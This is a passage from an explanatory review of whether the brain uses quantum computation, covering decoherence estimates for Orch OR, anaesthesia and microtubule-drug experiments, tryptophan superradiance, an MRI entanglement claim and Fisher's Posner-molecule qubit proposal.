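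These estimates are for one tubulin, but Orch OR needs 2 × 10^10 of them to share a superposition for 25 milliseconds. Disturbing any one of them can reveal which state they are all in. In these formulas, the loss of coherence grows with the square of the time, so if each tubulin has its own nearest ion, the decoherence time is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tubulins. For 2 × 10^10 tubulins, it is shorter by a factor of about 140,000. Even the favourable estimate of 2 × 10^-4 seconds falls to about 10^-9 seconds, and the estimate of 1.5 × 10^-9 seconds for a moving electron falls to about 10^-14 seconds.

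Hameroff and Penrose later suggested that collapse occurs after 10^-8 seconds, but this does not avoid the problem. It requires 5 × 10^16 tubulins, and with that many, the same scaling reduces the state's lifetime from 2 × 10^-4 seconds to about 10^-12 seconds. By these rough estimates, that is still ten thousand times too short.

Hagan and colleagues also point out that the derivation assumes the ion and the microtubule hardly change before decoherence is complete, which is not true for times as long as 10^-4 seconds. This affects their own result more than Tegmark's, because an ion barely moves in 10^-13 seconds, but a sodium ion can diffuse nearly a micrometre in 10^-4 seconds. A formula that keeps the ion 14 nanometres away is unreliable over that longer period, and the true decoherence time could be longer or shorter.

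### Why the time appears to grow with temperature

Tegmark's formula contains √T, so it gives longer decoherence times in hotter surroundings. Hagan and colleagues consider this a basic error, since physicists cool quantum devices to protect them. Salari, Tuszynski and colleagues repeat the objection in *Plausibility of Quantum Coherent States in Biological Systems* (2010). The formula that gives the more favourable figure of 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds contains the same √T, so if the error is fatal, it invalidates that figure too.

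The odd dependence comes from a cautious assumption Tegmark made. Decoherence is faster when the ion's position is more uncertain, because the ion then samples a wider range of forces. He used the smallest uncertainty quantum mechanics allows, about ħ/√(mkT), or 0.008 nanometres at body temperature. This minimum shrinks as the temperature rises. An ion's position in a warm fluid is usually much less certain than that, so a more realistic value should shorten the decoherence time.

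Rosa and Faber gave the most detailed answer to the objection in *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004). They show that the formula applies only while the uncertainty in the ion's position is small compared with its distance from the microtubule. At very low temperatures that uncertainty is larger, and a different formula applies, in which the decoherence time grows as the temperature falls. With the numbers above, the second formula would apply only below about a ten-thousandth of a kelvin, so it doesn't apply to a living brain.

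Rosa and Faber also put Tegmark's larger separation into the dipole formula and obtained about 10^-10 seconds. Their summary table lists 10^-16 seconds for the dipole case, but their stated inputs support a figure close to the 10^-10 in their text. They conclude that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence.

They do not reject quantum theories of the brain altogether. They suggest that decoherence, rather than gravity as Penrose proposes, could collapse the quantum state. A coherent state would build up in the microtubules until it reached a critical size and its surroundings destroyed it. They acknowledge that this would mean giving up Penrose's non-algorithmic account of the mind.

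### Water, gel and later estimates

Water molecules can line up in layers near a surface, and some physicists also defend long coherence by arguing that this ordered water could shield a microtubule. Tegmark accepted that water inside the tube might be part of the quantum system, which is one reason he left collisions with water out of his calculation. He thought this was less likely for the water outside, which fills the whole cell.

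Hagan and colleagues add a second layer of protection. Actin, another protein of the cell's scaffolding, can form a gel around bundles of microtubules. They suggest that the gel and the ordered water could keep disturbances hundreds of nanometres away, extending coherence to between 10^-2 and 10^-1 seconds. Only this version reaches the 25 milliseconds that Orch OR needs. It depends on the femtometre separation and on the gel keeping mobile ions out of the whole region, but an actin gel is an open, water-filled mesh that small ions can pass through.

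Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos (2025), in *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*, propose that the shielding comes from inside the tube. They treat the microtubule as a cavity, like the mirrored boxes in which physicists trap light, and assume that strong forces between tubulin and the ordered water overwhelm outside disturbances. On that assumption, they calculate that coherence would last 10^-7 to 10^-6 seconds and be lost mainly when packets of energy leak out through the wall. An earlier account of the cavity model, *Quantum Mechanical Aspects of Cell Microtubules* (2010), acknowledges that various complications make accurate estimates difficult and that "the actual situation may be very different".

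If the cavity does not work as supposed, Mavromatos and colleagues accept a much lower figure, citing Xiang, Tang and Yan. *A primary model of decoherence in neuronal microtubules* treats the charged fluid around a tubulin as a plasma, with waves of charge that pull on the tubulin's dipole. It gives a decoherence time of 1 to 100 femtoseconds (10^-15 to 10^-13 seconds), even with dielectric constants from 24 to 240. This is close to Tegmark's figure, although it comes from a different model. A review, *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025), uses the same range as a reference point for other biological systems.

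Mavromatos and colleagues think the cavity could let a microtubule compute the best route for a signal. They calculate that a wave of dipoles moving at up to 155 metres per second would cross a tube a micrometre long in about 10^-8 seconds, well within the coherence time. But elsewhere they list speeds of 2 to 20 metres per second and an average length of 25 micrometres, which give a crossing time of 1 to 12 microseconds, longer than the coherence is supposed to last. Their theory also has no role for gravity. They expect ordinary electric forces to end the superposition, so on their account Orch OR would be wrong about what causes the collapse, even if coherence does last a microsecond.

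Some other calculations leave the answer open. Naskar and Joarder (2023), in *Quantum decoherence in Microtubules*, derive a decoherence time that contains an unknown constant for how strongly tubulin interacts with its surroundings. They leave its value to future work, so they don't give an actual time. In a second model, where the surroundings consist of spins, the superposition survives if tubulin switches between its states strongly enough to outweigh the disturbance from the spins, but they don't establish that real tubulin does.

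Dewan (2026), in *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, argues that Tegmark wrongly treats each disturbance as independent of the last. In a real fluid, a push in one direction tends to continue for a short time, called the correlation time. Dewan finds that the decoherence time is then

τ ≈ √(τ_T τ_c)

where τ_T is the time without memory and τ_c is the correlation time. For water, τ_c is 10^-14 to 10^-13 seconds. Together with Tegmark's 10^-20 seconds, this raises the figure for a neuron to at most about 3 × 10^-17 seconds, and Dewan agrees that superpositions of neurons remain irrelevant.

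Dewan thinks the correction could be important for microtubules, where the correlation time may be much longer. But to raise the decoherence time from 10^-13 seconds to 25 milliseconds, the correlation time would have to be about 200 years. The correction also may not apply to microtubules. It replaces steady exponential decay with decay that starts slowly and grows with the square of time, and Tegmark's microtubule calculation already has that form.

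Kopel (2026), in *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop*, notes that estimates for the same proposal span twelve orders of magnitude because researchers dispute the inputs. Kopel suggests counting how many rounds of interaction a quantum system can complete before it loses the ability to carry entanglement. A microsecond of coherence is long enough for a thousand computational steps of a nanosecond each, but too short for a single step that takes a millisecond. A theory therefore has to specify which interaction does the processing and how fast it runs, as well as how long a state can be stored.

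### Lasers and photosynthesis

Defenders often point to quantum effects that survive in warm conditions. A laser produces coherent light at room temperature because an outside source continuously supplies it with energy. Hagan and colleagues suggest that energy from GTP could similarly sustain coherence in microtubules by ordering the water and driving the actin gel, provided that it arrives faster than decoherence destroys the quantum state.

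A laser is a poor model for a quantum computer, though. Its light waves stay in step even as photons escape and new ones replace them. But one escaping photon can ruin a superposition of two distinguishable states if it reveals which state the system is in, and adding more energy does not undo that. Quantum computers need error correction, which detects damage without revealing the data. Hagan and colleagues propose that computation could run along the columns of a microtubule while error correction runs around its helical paths. They do not describe how tubulins would detect and repair errors.

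Salari and colleagues also calculate, correctly, that heat radiation alone would leave a superposed tubulin coherent for around 10^6 seconds, or more than a week. But they recognise that collisions are the main threat. Kopel estimates that heat radiation destroys coherence more than twenty orders of magnitude more slowly than collisions, electric forces and vibrations do.

Photosynthesis is a closer comparison because it happens in proteins. When a plant or alga absorbs light, the energy passes between pigment molecules before driving chemical reactions. Mavromatos and colleagues describe an experiment on marine algae in which a 25-femtosecond laser pulse excited a group of eight pigments at room temperature. Oscillations in the response lasted about 400 femtoseconds, and the experimenters interpreted them as quantum coherence between pigments about 2 nanometres apart. *The feasibility of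 coherent energy transfer in microtubules* notes that the light-absorbing amino acids in tubulin are arranged similarly to these pigments, and uses computer modelling to investigate whether energy could move coherently between them.

Such oscillations are hard to interpret because the pulse sets atoms vibrating as well as exciting electrons. Coherence between electronic states can fade while the vibrations continue. *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* gives estimates of up to 100 femtoseconds for decoherence in photosynthetic systems, a quarter of the figure from the algae.

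Even 400 femtoseconds is about 60 billion times shorter than 25 milliseconds. It can be long enough for energy to move between neighbouring molecules, and Mavromatos and colleagues first suggest it might be enough for small groups of tubulins too. But they later conclude that times this short are unsuitable for quantum computation in microtubules, where entanglement would have to extend much further. Photosynthesis shows that a warm protein can have brief quantum effects, but it isn't an example of coherence on the timescale of a spike.

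### A protected system that has to affect neurons

One of Tegmark's arguments does not depend on microtubules. Suppose some undiscovered part of the brain can hold a superposition for a long time. To affect what a person does or experiences, that part must at some point interact with neurons. If its two states lead to different patterns of firing, the neurons carry information about which state it is in, and that information quickly spreads to their surroundings. The undiscovered part then decoheres along with the neurons.

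Hagan and colleagues answer that the microtubules could alternate between isolation and communication. The actin gel would surround them while they compute, then turn back to liquid so that they can exchange signals with the rest of the cell. This is a good reply in principle, because a laboratory quantum computer also works in isolation until someone measures the result, and losing the superposition at that stage does no harm. Tegmark's argument rules out a lasting superposition of different thoughts or firing patterns, but not a hidden quantum computation that passes only its final answer to neurons.

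The biological requirements are harder to meet. For 40 conscious moments a second, the gel would have to form, seal off the microtubules and dissolve within 25 milliseconds each time, and gravity would have to collapse the quantum state before the gel dissolved. Hagan and colleagues cite evidence that actin changes quickly on both sides of synapses, but this doesn't show that actin isolates the microtubules Orch OR relies on, which are in the cell body and dendrites.

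The input signal may also be too weak. The figures that Mavromatos and colleagues use imply that the electric field of a passing spike changes the energy of a tubulin's dipole by about 7 thousandths of an electronvolt, though they print a value ten times smaller. Random thermal energy at body temperature is larger, at 27 thousandths. They conclude that the field could not switch the dipole unless something in the cell amplified it.

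## Experiments on microtubules, light and anaesthesia

The decoherence times published for microtubules come from calculations, and some defenders of quantum theories think that experiments have since overtaken them. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, makes the fullest case for this. Michael Wiest is a neuroscientist at Wellesley College in Massachusetts whose laboratory carried out one of the experiments. He argues roughly as follows:

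1. Anaesthetic gases cause unconsciousness at least partly by binding to microtubules.
2. The obvious classical explanation, that they disrupt transport along microtubules and so weaken synapses, has no support at present.
3. Quantum effects occur in microtubules at room temperature, and anaesthetics weaken them.
4. MRI scans have detected an entangled state in the living human brain that is present in waking and absent in sleep.
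5. A shared quantum state of many microtubules, which anaesthetics disrupt, would explain all of this.

Wiest's subject is consciousness. Changing an estimate of the brain's computing power would require a longer chain of claims: that microtubules affect anaesthesia, that quantum effects occur in them, and that these effects last, carry information, alter which neurons fire, and compute something that a count of synaptic signals would miss.

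### One target or many

The better an anaesthetic gas dissolves in olive oil, the less of it a patient needs. This rule, the Meyer–Overton correlation, holds over several orders of magnitude for chemically very different gases. Their effects also add up. Half a dose of isoflurane plus half a dose of cyclopropane works like a full dose of either, although isoflurane acts fairly strongly on the receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical, and cyclopropane barely affects them.

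Wiest infers that the gases probably share one main target. He cites a 2008 review in which Edmond Eger and colleagues found that no ion channel or combination of channels explained the pattern, and notes that they did not rule out microtubules. He also cites computer models in which the strength of an anaesthetic's binding to tubulin predicted its potency.

This makes microtubules a reasonable candidate, but it is weak evidence that the gases act on a single target. As Wiest acknowledges, they bind to oily pockets in many proteins. A gas that dissolves well in oil should bind well in most of these pockets, so the correlation could also appear if the gases acted on several proteins.

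Animal experiments point to several routes by which anaesthetics act. Wiest accepts that mice without working GABA receptors are somewhat resistant to isoflurane. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (2025) reports that clinical concentrations of isoflurane activate a calcium channel inside cells, and that mice with a version of the channel that does not respond to isoflurane are harder to anaesthetise. *Parafacial GABAergic neurone ablation induces behavioural resistance to volatile anaesthetic-induced hypnosis* (2025) reports that mice became resistant to volatile anaesthetics after researchers destroyed a group of inhibitory neurons in the brainstem. All of these routes work through ordinary electrical and chemical signalling.

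### A microtubule drug in rats

Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) report the experiment from Wiest's laboratory in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. Epothilone B is a cancer drug that reaches the brain and stops microtubules from disassembling. Eight male rats breathed 4% isoflurane in repeated sessions, and the researchers timed how long each rat took to lose its righting reflex, which makes an animal on its back turn over. After three to six sessions each rat received the drug, and the sessions continued for up to 22 days. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

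After the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 109 seconds. Seven of the eight took longer on average.

The main weakness is that every drug session came after every control session. Rats can build up tolerance to isoflurane, and there was no untreated group on the same schedule. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance contributed no more than about 40 seconds, based on 2.5 seconds a day over 16 days, but their other data make that limit uncertain. Four rats that never received the drug also came to take 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness, over about 70 days. In more frequent sessions after a break, the same four slowed by 4.5 seconds a day, or 72 seconds over 16 days. Yet in pairs of sessions exactly two days apart, these rats seemed, if anything, to lose consciousness sooner the second time.

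When the researchers left out eight outliers measured after the injection, the confidence interval for the drug's effect fell to between 13 and 43 seconds. The effect was still statistically significant, but no longer clearly larger than the 40 seconds that tolerance might explain.

### The opposite result in mice

In *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, Li, You and Martyn (2025) avoided the problem of order by randomly assigning mice to a drug or to salt water. Each group had 11 or 12 male mice, and treatment lasted two to five weeks. Without knowing which mice had received which drug, the researchers then raised the isoflurane in small steps and recorded when each mouse lost its righting reflex.

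| Drug | Effect on microtubules | Isoflurane at which half the mice lost the reflex | Same measure after salt water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilises | 0.75% | 0.97% |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilises | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| Vinblastine | Breaks up | 0.74% | 0.98% |
| Morphine | Indirect | 1.16% | 0.97% |

Defenders of Orch OR predict that drugs which stabilise microtubules should make animals harder to anaesthetise. Paclitaxel made them slightly harder to anaesthetise. But epothilone D, a stabiliser closely related to the drug in the rat study, made mice considerably easier to anaesthetise, and so did vinblastine, which destabilises microtubules.

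Ma and Wang nevertheless write in *Quantum theories of consciousness* (2026) that the mouse study "broadly replicated" the rat study. Wiest's later paper *Conscious active inference II* (2025) says it "dramatically confirmed" that such drugs interact with isoflurane. The second description is fair, since all the drugs changed the mice's sensitivity, but a result in the other direction gives little support to a theory that predicts resistance.

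The two studies differ in species, drug, dose and method, so the mouse result does not show that the rat result was wrong. The mouse study also has problems. Li and colleagues gave the control mice plain salt water, without the solvents used for some of the drugs, and the two control groups differed greatly in how quickly the anaesthetic took effect. In a small subgroup, mice on epothilone D also had more carbon dioxide in their blood, so they may have been breathing less well. Breathing matters in the rat study too, because at 4% isoflurane the time the anaesthetic takes to work depends partly on how fast the gas reaches the rat's brain.

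The evidence from patients is weaker. Khan and colleagues describe a study of breast cancer surgery in which women who had received taxanes, a family of drugs that includes paclitaxel, had a larger rise in blood pressure at the first incision and needed more opioids. Their heart rates and the amount of anaesthetic they received did not differ. Taxanes also enter the brain poorly, so an effect outside the brain could be responsible.

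### Ordinary routes from microtubules to anaesthesia

If drugs that act on microtubules do change how isoflurane works, they may do so by disrupting transport within neurons. Neurons move supplies to their synapses along microtubules, so a drug that interfered with this could alter how they signal.

Wiest rejects this explanation because isoflurane seems to weaken synapses through other molecules. Experiments have implicated syntaxin 1A, a protein that helps release chemical messengers, and mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. But this evidence concerns isoflurane, and the rat experiment varied epothilone B. Epothilone B could have changed the rats' synapses over the days before a session, and isoflurane could then have acted on those synapses entirely through ion channels and receptors. The delay would then appear even if isoflurane did not act on microtubules. Khan and colleagues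 accept that a change in microtubules could conceivably affect syntaxin 1A.

Delays of this kind have other causes. *Microglia facilitate and stabilize the response to general anesthesia* reports that mice without microglia, the brain's immune cells, also take longer to become anaesthetised and wake sooner. A slower onset therefore does not show which molecule an anaesthetic acts on.

Anaesthetics can also affect microtubules by purely chemical means. *Transient changes in white matter microstructure during general anesthesia* (2021) describes evidence that anaesthetics cause cells to attach extra phosphate groups to tau, the protein that helps hold microtubules together. So the first step in the argument, that anaesthetics affect microtubules, has some experimental support, but none of that evidence shows a specifically quantum effect.

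### Energy passing between tryptophans

Two groups have looked for quantum effects directly by shining ultraviolet light on microtubules in solution. The tryptophan in tubulin absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of the energy as a faint glow. Before that happens, the energy can pass to a neighbouring molecule.

In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2023), Kalra, Benny and colleagues, including Penrose and Hameroff, measured how far the energy travels. They attached a dye to some of the tubulins in a solution of pig tubulin. An excited tryptophan near a dye molecule loses its energy to the dye, so its glow fades sooner. By varying the amount of dye, the team worked out how far energy moved before reaching it: about 6.6 nanometres in microtubules, slightly less than the length of one tubulin, and 4 nanometres in separate tubulins.

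Förster theory, the standard account of how energy moves between molecules through their electric fields, predicted a distance of only 1.5 nanometres. Ma and Wang interpret the difference as evidence for quantum-coherent movement, in which the energy spreads over several molecules at once. That is possible, but Kalra and colleagues also suggest more ordinary explanations. Their simulation treats each molecule as a single point, which is inaccurate when molecules are very close together, and it leaves out the overlap between the molecules' electron clouds. They also regard the measured distance as reliable only to an order of magnitude.

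The experiment matters to Wiest because anaesthetics reduced the distance the energy travelled, by 13% to 5.8 nanometres with isoflurane and by 16% to 5.6 nanometres with etomidate. However, picrotoxin, a drug that causes convulsions, also reduced the transfer of energy to the dye, so this effect is unlikely to be how anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Kalra and colleagues themselves doubt that living things use tubulin's ability to gather light.

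### Ultraviolet superradiance

Kurian's estimate of life's computing capacity is based on superradiance. This effect has a classical counterpart in radio aerials, which radiate more strongly when a row of them emits in step.

In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, Babcock, Montes-Cabrera, Kurian and colleagues (2024) simulated networks of more than 100,000 tryptophans. They predicted that bundles of microtubules like those in a neuron's output fibre could emit light thousands of times faster than a single tryptophan.

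The laboratory part of the study was much more modest. The team measured the quantum yield, which is the fraction of absorbed photons that a sample emits again, using pig tubulin and microtubules about 2 micrometres long:

| Sample | Yield before correction | Yield from tryptophan, 280 nm light | Yield from tryptophan, 295 nm light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tryptophan | 12.4% | 12.4% | 11.4% |
| Separate tubulins | 6.8% | 10.6% | 10.9% |
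| Microtubules | 10.3–12.0% | 17.6% | 14.7% |

The correction is needed because tryptophan absorbs only about half of the 280-nanometre light that tubulin absorbs. At 295 nanometres almost nothing except tryptophan absorbs light, so the comparison is cleaner. The yield at that wavelength rises by 35% when tubulins join into microtubules, which is less than twice the combined uncertainty of the two measurements. At 280 nanometres it rises by 66%.

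A higher yield is what superradiance would produce, but other things can produce it as well. If Γ is the rate at which a molecule loses energy as light and Γ_nr is the rate at which it loses energy in other ways, then

quantum yield = Γ / (Γ + Γ_nr)

The increase from 10.6% to 17.6% could mean that Γ rose by 80%, as superradiance predicts. It could equally mean that Γ_nr fell by 44%, because tryptophans in an assembled microtubule have different surroundings. Babcock and colleagues think this unlikely, since Γ_nr seemed to rise when tryptophan was built into tubulin. But they also note that tryptophan's yield varies from about a tenth to nearly three times its value in water, depending on the protein. They urge caution because they did not measure how quickly the glow fades, which they would need to know to separate the two explanations.

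They also did not test the larger structures, where they predict the strongest effects, because of problems with scattered light and impure samples. In their simulation of a centriole, a barrel of 27 microtubules that helps to organise the cell, the fastest state emitted light about 3,600 times faster than a single tryptophan. When they added irregularities comparable to thermal energy at room temperature, it emitted only about 20 times faster.

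The source of the light is also uncertain. An ultraviolet photon of 280 nanometres carries about 170 times the typical thermal energy at body temperature, so heat cannot supply it. Cells do emit a very faint light when they use oxygen, but Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that its connection with tryptophan networks is far from clear.

*Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* (2026) proposes two useful tests. One would repeat the yield measurements with isoflurane, propofol and xenon while also measuring how long the glow lasts. The other would replace particular tryptophans with other amino acids to see whether the increase in yield disappears. Quantum effects in microtubules are plausible, as they are in many proteins that absorb light, but the measurements so far do not establish superradiance.

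### How long the effects last

None of the experiments that Wiest cites measured how long a superposition of tubulins survives. Ma and Wang treat energy that persists in microtubules for about 10^-8 seconds as evidence of a quantum state lasting that long. But energy can keep hopping from molecule to molecule long after interference between the routes has disappeared, so how long it stays in a protein does not show how long a superposition stays coherent.

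The energy is also short-lived. For random movement across a surface, distance² = 4 × diffusion rate × time, so the figures from Kalra and colleagues imply that it lasts about 3.5 nanoseconds. That is about 7 million times shorter than the 25-millisecond conscious moment in Orch OR.

Superradiance would shorten the time further, because it makes molecules release their energy sooner. Babcock and colleagues estimate that the brightest states would last hundreds of femtoseconds. Their simulations also contain "dark" states that would take tens of seconds to emit their light. That figure leaves out energy lost by other routes, which would end these states in about 0.3 nanoseconds at the rate the team uses for tryptophan in water.

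Superradiance also involves different quantum states from those in Orch OR. In superradiance, neighbouring tryptophans share the energy of a photon, whereas Orch OR proposes that the nuclei of 2 × 10^10 tubulins are in two places at once. Even firm evidence of superradiance would therefore do little to show whether the superposition in Orch OR can survive in a cell.

### Resonances, memory and firing

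The experiments most relevant to computation come from Bandyopadhyay's group. In 2013, the group reported that single microtubules show electrical resonance and can switch between several electrical memory states.

If the memory result is right, a microtubule between electrodes can store information as a state that an experimenter sets and reads. That would be an ordinary electrical memory, which needs no superposition. The result would not establish whether neurons write to or read from such a memory.

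Later experiments used living neurons in culture. Khan and colleagues report that oscillations in a neuron's microtubules, at millions and billions of cycles per second, matched the firing of that neuron and of others better than its membrane voltage did. When Bandyopadhyay's group applied electromagnetic waves at the microtubules' resonant frequencies, the voltage difference between two neighbouring neurons changed.

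If these results hold up, they are the best evidence that microtubules influence firing. The correlation alone would not be enough, because firing lets charged particles into a neuron, and these could disturb its microtubules. The experiment with electromagnetic waves is stronger evidence because the researchers applied the waves and observed a result. But such waves can also heat a cell or act directly on its membrane. To rule out these explanations, experimenters would have to show that the same waves have no effect on neurons whose microtubules are missing or disabled.

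Ma and Wang, who are fairly sympathetic to this work, say that independent researchers have not yet shown that the effects in neurons are stable and reproducible. Even if the findings were replicated, they would fit a classical account in which microtubules vibrate and affect the cell's voltage. Such an account might raise estimates of the brain's computing power, but it would not imply that the brain is a quantum computer.

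### An MRI signal read as entanglement

In the remaining experiment, Kerskens and López Pérez scanned people with MRI. They first described it in a preprint, *Experimental evidence of non-classical brain functions*, and the version published in 2022 has "indications" instead of "evidence" in its title. The hydrogen nuclei in the body's water behave like tiny magnets, and an MRI scanner detects them. The researchers programmed the scanner to suppress the usual signals, so that any remaining signal might come from nuclei whose quantum states were linked.

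Researchers found small signal bursts that followed the heartbeat and resembled the brain's electrical response to each heartbeat. The bursts appeared when people were awake and faded when they slept. In a related study, measures of signal complexity correlated with cognitive performance, including working memory.

Kerskens and López Pérez based their interpretation on an argument from proposals for testing whether gravity is quantum. Anything that entangles two quantum systems cannot be purely classical. They took the hydrogen nuclei as the known quantum systems and an unidentified brain process as what entangled them, and concluded that the process must also be non-classical.

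This works only if the nuclei were entangled, which Warren (2023) disputed in a published comment. According to Ma and Wang, Warren argued that each heartbeat makes the brain pulsate and moves fluid through it, which can alter an MRI signal, and that small changes to the scanner's settings can create or remove signals like these. Magnetised water in one part of the brain also slightly changes the magnetic field elsewhere, which can imitate the signal expected from entangled nuclei. Kerskens and López Pérez maintain in a published reply (2023) that known interactions of this last kind did not produce their observations.

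Someone who claims to have detected entanglement has to rule out classical sources of the signal. Wiest objects that Warren gave no alternative classical account, but critics do not have to identify which classical source produced the signal. The signal's change during sleep does not rule out a classical source, because the movement of fluid in the brain may also change. *Theoretical advances and physiological insights from experimental indications of non-classical brain functions* (2025), a conference abstract on the MRI work, itself connects the signal's disappearance to the way fluid cleans the brain during sleep.

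Ma and Wang found no independent peer-reviewed replication as of April 2026. The result would also do little for microtubules in particular. The scanner detected nuclei in water, and the experiment did not identify the process that supposedly linked them. (Wiest cites another result on nuclear spin, a difference in anaesthetic strength between isotopes of xenon.)

### Whether anything is being computed

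Wiest supports the last link in the chain with indirect arguments, one of which is about human judgement. People who read a description of a politically active woman often rate "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller", although under ordinary probability it cannot be. People's answers to two questions can also depend on the order of the questions. Models that use the mathematics of quantum probability describe both effects well and have made some successful new predictions.

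These models describe patterns in people's answers without specifying what produces them. Researchers can run them on ordinary computers, so the patterns do not require quantum hardware. Wiest accepts that classical neural networks might account for the same data, though he doubts that such explanations are plausible or general enough.

Wiest's other argument is about memory. In the Hopfield network, a simple classical model of how neurons recall a pattern from part of it, capacity grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. A network of 100 neurons might reliably store 15 or 20 patterns. A proposed quantum version could store exponentially more, and Wiest suggests that this could help explain people's enormous memory for pictures. But that limit applies to one early model, and mathematicians have since found classical variants whose capacity also grows exponentially. Wiest himself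 calls these considerations circumstantial.

None of the experiments he cites identified a calculation that microtubules perform. A direct test would need a task that neurons can do, and a way to destroy the quantum effect while leaving transport, ion channels and the rest of the cell intact. If the neurons then failed at the task, an estimate of the brain's computing power should include the quantum effect.

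## Nuclear spins as a longer-lived alternative

Most of the quantum states proposed for microtubules involve electric charges or dipoles, which the surrounding water and ions disturb almost at once. The nuclei of some atoms are much better isolated. In *Quantum Cognition* (2015), Matthew Fisher, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, proposed that the brain might use phosphorus nuclei as qubits. He used what he describes as reverse engineering, listing what a quantum processor in the brain would need and then searching biochemistry for a substance or reaction to meet each need.

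### Why phosphorus

A nucleus can have a spin of 0, 1/2, 1, 3/2 and so on. A nucleus with spin 0 is not magnetic and can't serve as a qubit. One with spin 1/2 has two states, up and down. A nucleus with a higher spin also has an electric quadrupole moment, which means its charge is slightly stretched or flattened. Uneven electric fields from neighbouring atoms can twist such a nucleus, and in a cell they are the main cause of its decoherence. A spin-1/2 nucleus has no quadrupole moment, so only magnetic fields disturb it, and their effect is weaker.

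Fisher gives a coherence time of about 10 seconds for dissolved lithium-7, which has spin 3/2. Lithium-6 has spin 1, but its coherence can last 5 minutes because its quadrupole moment is very small.

Among the common elements and ions of living things, only hydrogen and phosphorus have spin-1/2 nuclei. Cells carry phosphorus in phosphate ions, which consist of one phosphorus atom and four oxygen atoms. A phosphate ion can diffuse across a cell in about a hundredth of a second. But the ion usually binds a hydrogen nucleus, whose magnetism cuts the coherence time of the phosphorus spin to about a second.

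Fisher turned to the Posner molecule for longer storage. It is a cluster about a nanometre wide with nine calcium ions and six phosphates. Almost all calcium and oxygen nuclei have spin 0, so the six phosphorus nuclei are usually the only magnetic nuclei in the cluster.

### From an enzyme to a firing neuron

The proposed mechanism has five steps:

1. An enzyme splits pyrophosphate, which consists of two joined phosphates. The two phosphorus spins leave in an entangled state called a singlet, in which they always point in opposite directions.
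2. Outside the cells, the phosphates combine with calcium to form Posner molecules. If two phosphates from the same pair join different clusters, those clusters become entangled.
3. After a neuron releases the chemical messenger glutamate, it takes back the small sacs that held it, along with some of the surrounding fluid. Any Posner molecules in the fluid dissolve as the sac turns acidic. A transport protein moves their phosphates into the cell, where they form new clusters.
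4. Two clusters in the neuron meet. Whether they bind depends on the states of their spins.
5. Acid breaks up the bound clusters, releasing 18 calcium ions. The calcium triggers more glutamate release, which makes the next neuron more likely to fire.

The enzyme has to favour singlets, and Fisher derives this from the rule that swapping the two identical phosphorus nuclei in pyrophosphate must reverse the sign of the molecule's quantum state. The way the molecule can rotate therefore depends on how its spins are paired. In Fisher's model, the molecule must turn inside the enzyme before it can split, and it can turn clockwise or anticlockwise. The amplitudes for the two routes reinforce each other if the spins form a singlet, but cancel if they form one of the three other possible states, called triplets, so molecules in those states cannot split.

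The cancellation is complete only if both turns are equally easy, as Fisher assumes. The enzyme would also have to slow the molecule almost to a stop, because the effect is negligible while the molecule tumbles rapidly in water.

The binding rule also depends on symmetry. Fisher's Posner molecule looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees. He labels its combined spin state −1, 0 or +1, according to how this turn changes the state, and calls the label the pseudospin. Two Posner molecules can bind only if their pseudospins add up to zero. If the pseudospins are random, three of the nine combinations qualify, so a pair can bind a third of the time.

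Suppose that clusters A and B are in one neuron, and that each is entangled with a partner of opposite pseudospin in a second neuron. Whenever the pseudospins of A and B add up to zero, so do those of their partners. The two neurons would therefore release calcium together more often than they would by chance.

### From three weeks to less than a second

Fisher's estimate of the coherence time starts with the hydrogen nuclei in nearby water, whose magnetism would turn a phosphorus spin at about 10^3 cycles per second. But the cluster tumbles about 10^11 times a second, so the disturbances keep changing direction and mostly cancel:

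coherence time ≈ tumbling rate / (disturbance rate)² = 10^11 / (10^3)² = 10^5 seconds

That is about a day. Swift, Fisher and Van de Walle (2017), in *Posner molecules*, later raised the estimate to 21 days.

Player and Hore (2018), in *Posner qubits*, pointed out that the phosphorus nuclei in a cluster also disturb one another. Allowing for this, they calculated that entanglement between two clusters could last at most 37 minutes, assuming rigid clusters in pure water. A real cluster might stick to a protein, exchange phosphates with the fluid or meet magnetic oxygen molecules, and any of these would shorten the entanglement. Player and Hore thought it more likely to last a few seconds than half an hour.

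They also found a problem that arises even without outside disturbance. The six spins in each cluster interact weakly, and within a second these interactions spread the original pair's entanglement among the other spins. The pair becomes entangled again only occasionally, when the oscillations come back into step.

In *The Biological Qubit* (2022), Agarwal, Kattnig and colleagues repeated the calculation for 102 possible shapes of the Posner molecule. In 95% of them, the entanglement disappeared in less than a second and did not return. The latest it reappeared in any shape was after 119 seconds.

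Agarwal and colleagues found that entanglement lasted longer in a smaller cluster, the calcium phosphate dimer, which has four phosphates instead of the Posner molecule's six. It lasted for hundreds of seconds because with fewer interacting spins, fewer oscillations can fall out of step. The dimer seemed about as stable as the Posner molecule, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had observed a dimer.

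| Calculation | Cluster | How long entanglement or coherence lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | Posner molecule | About a day |
| Swift and colleagues | Posner molecule | 21 days |
| Player and Hore | Posner molecule | At most 37 minutes, probably a few seconds |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Posner molecule | Less than a second in 95% of shapes |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Dimer | 100 to 1,000 seconds |

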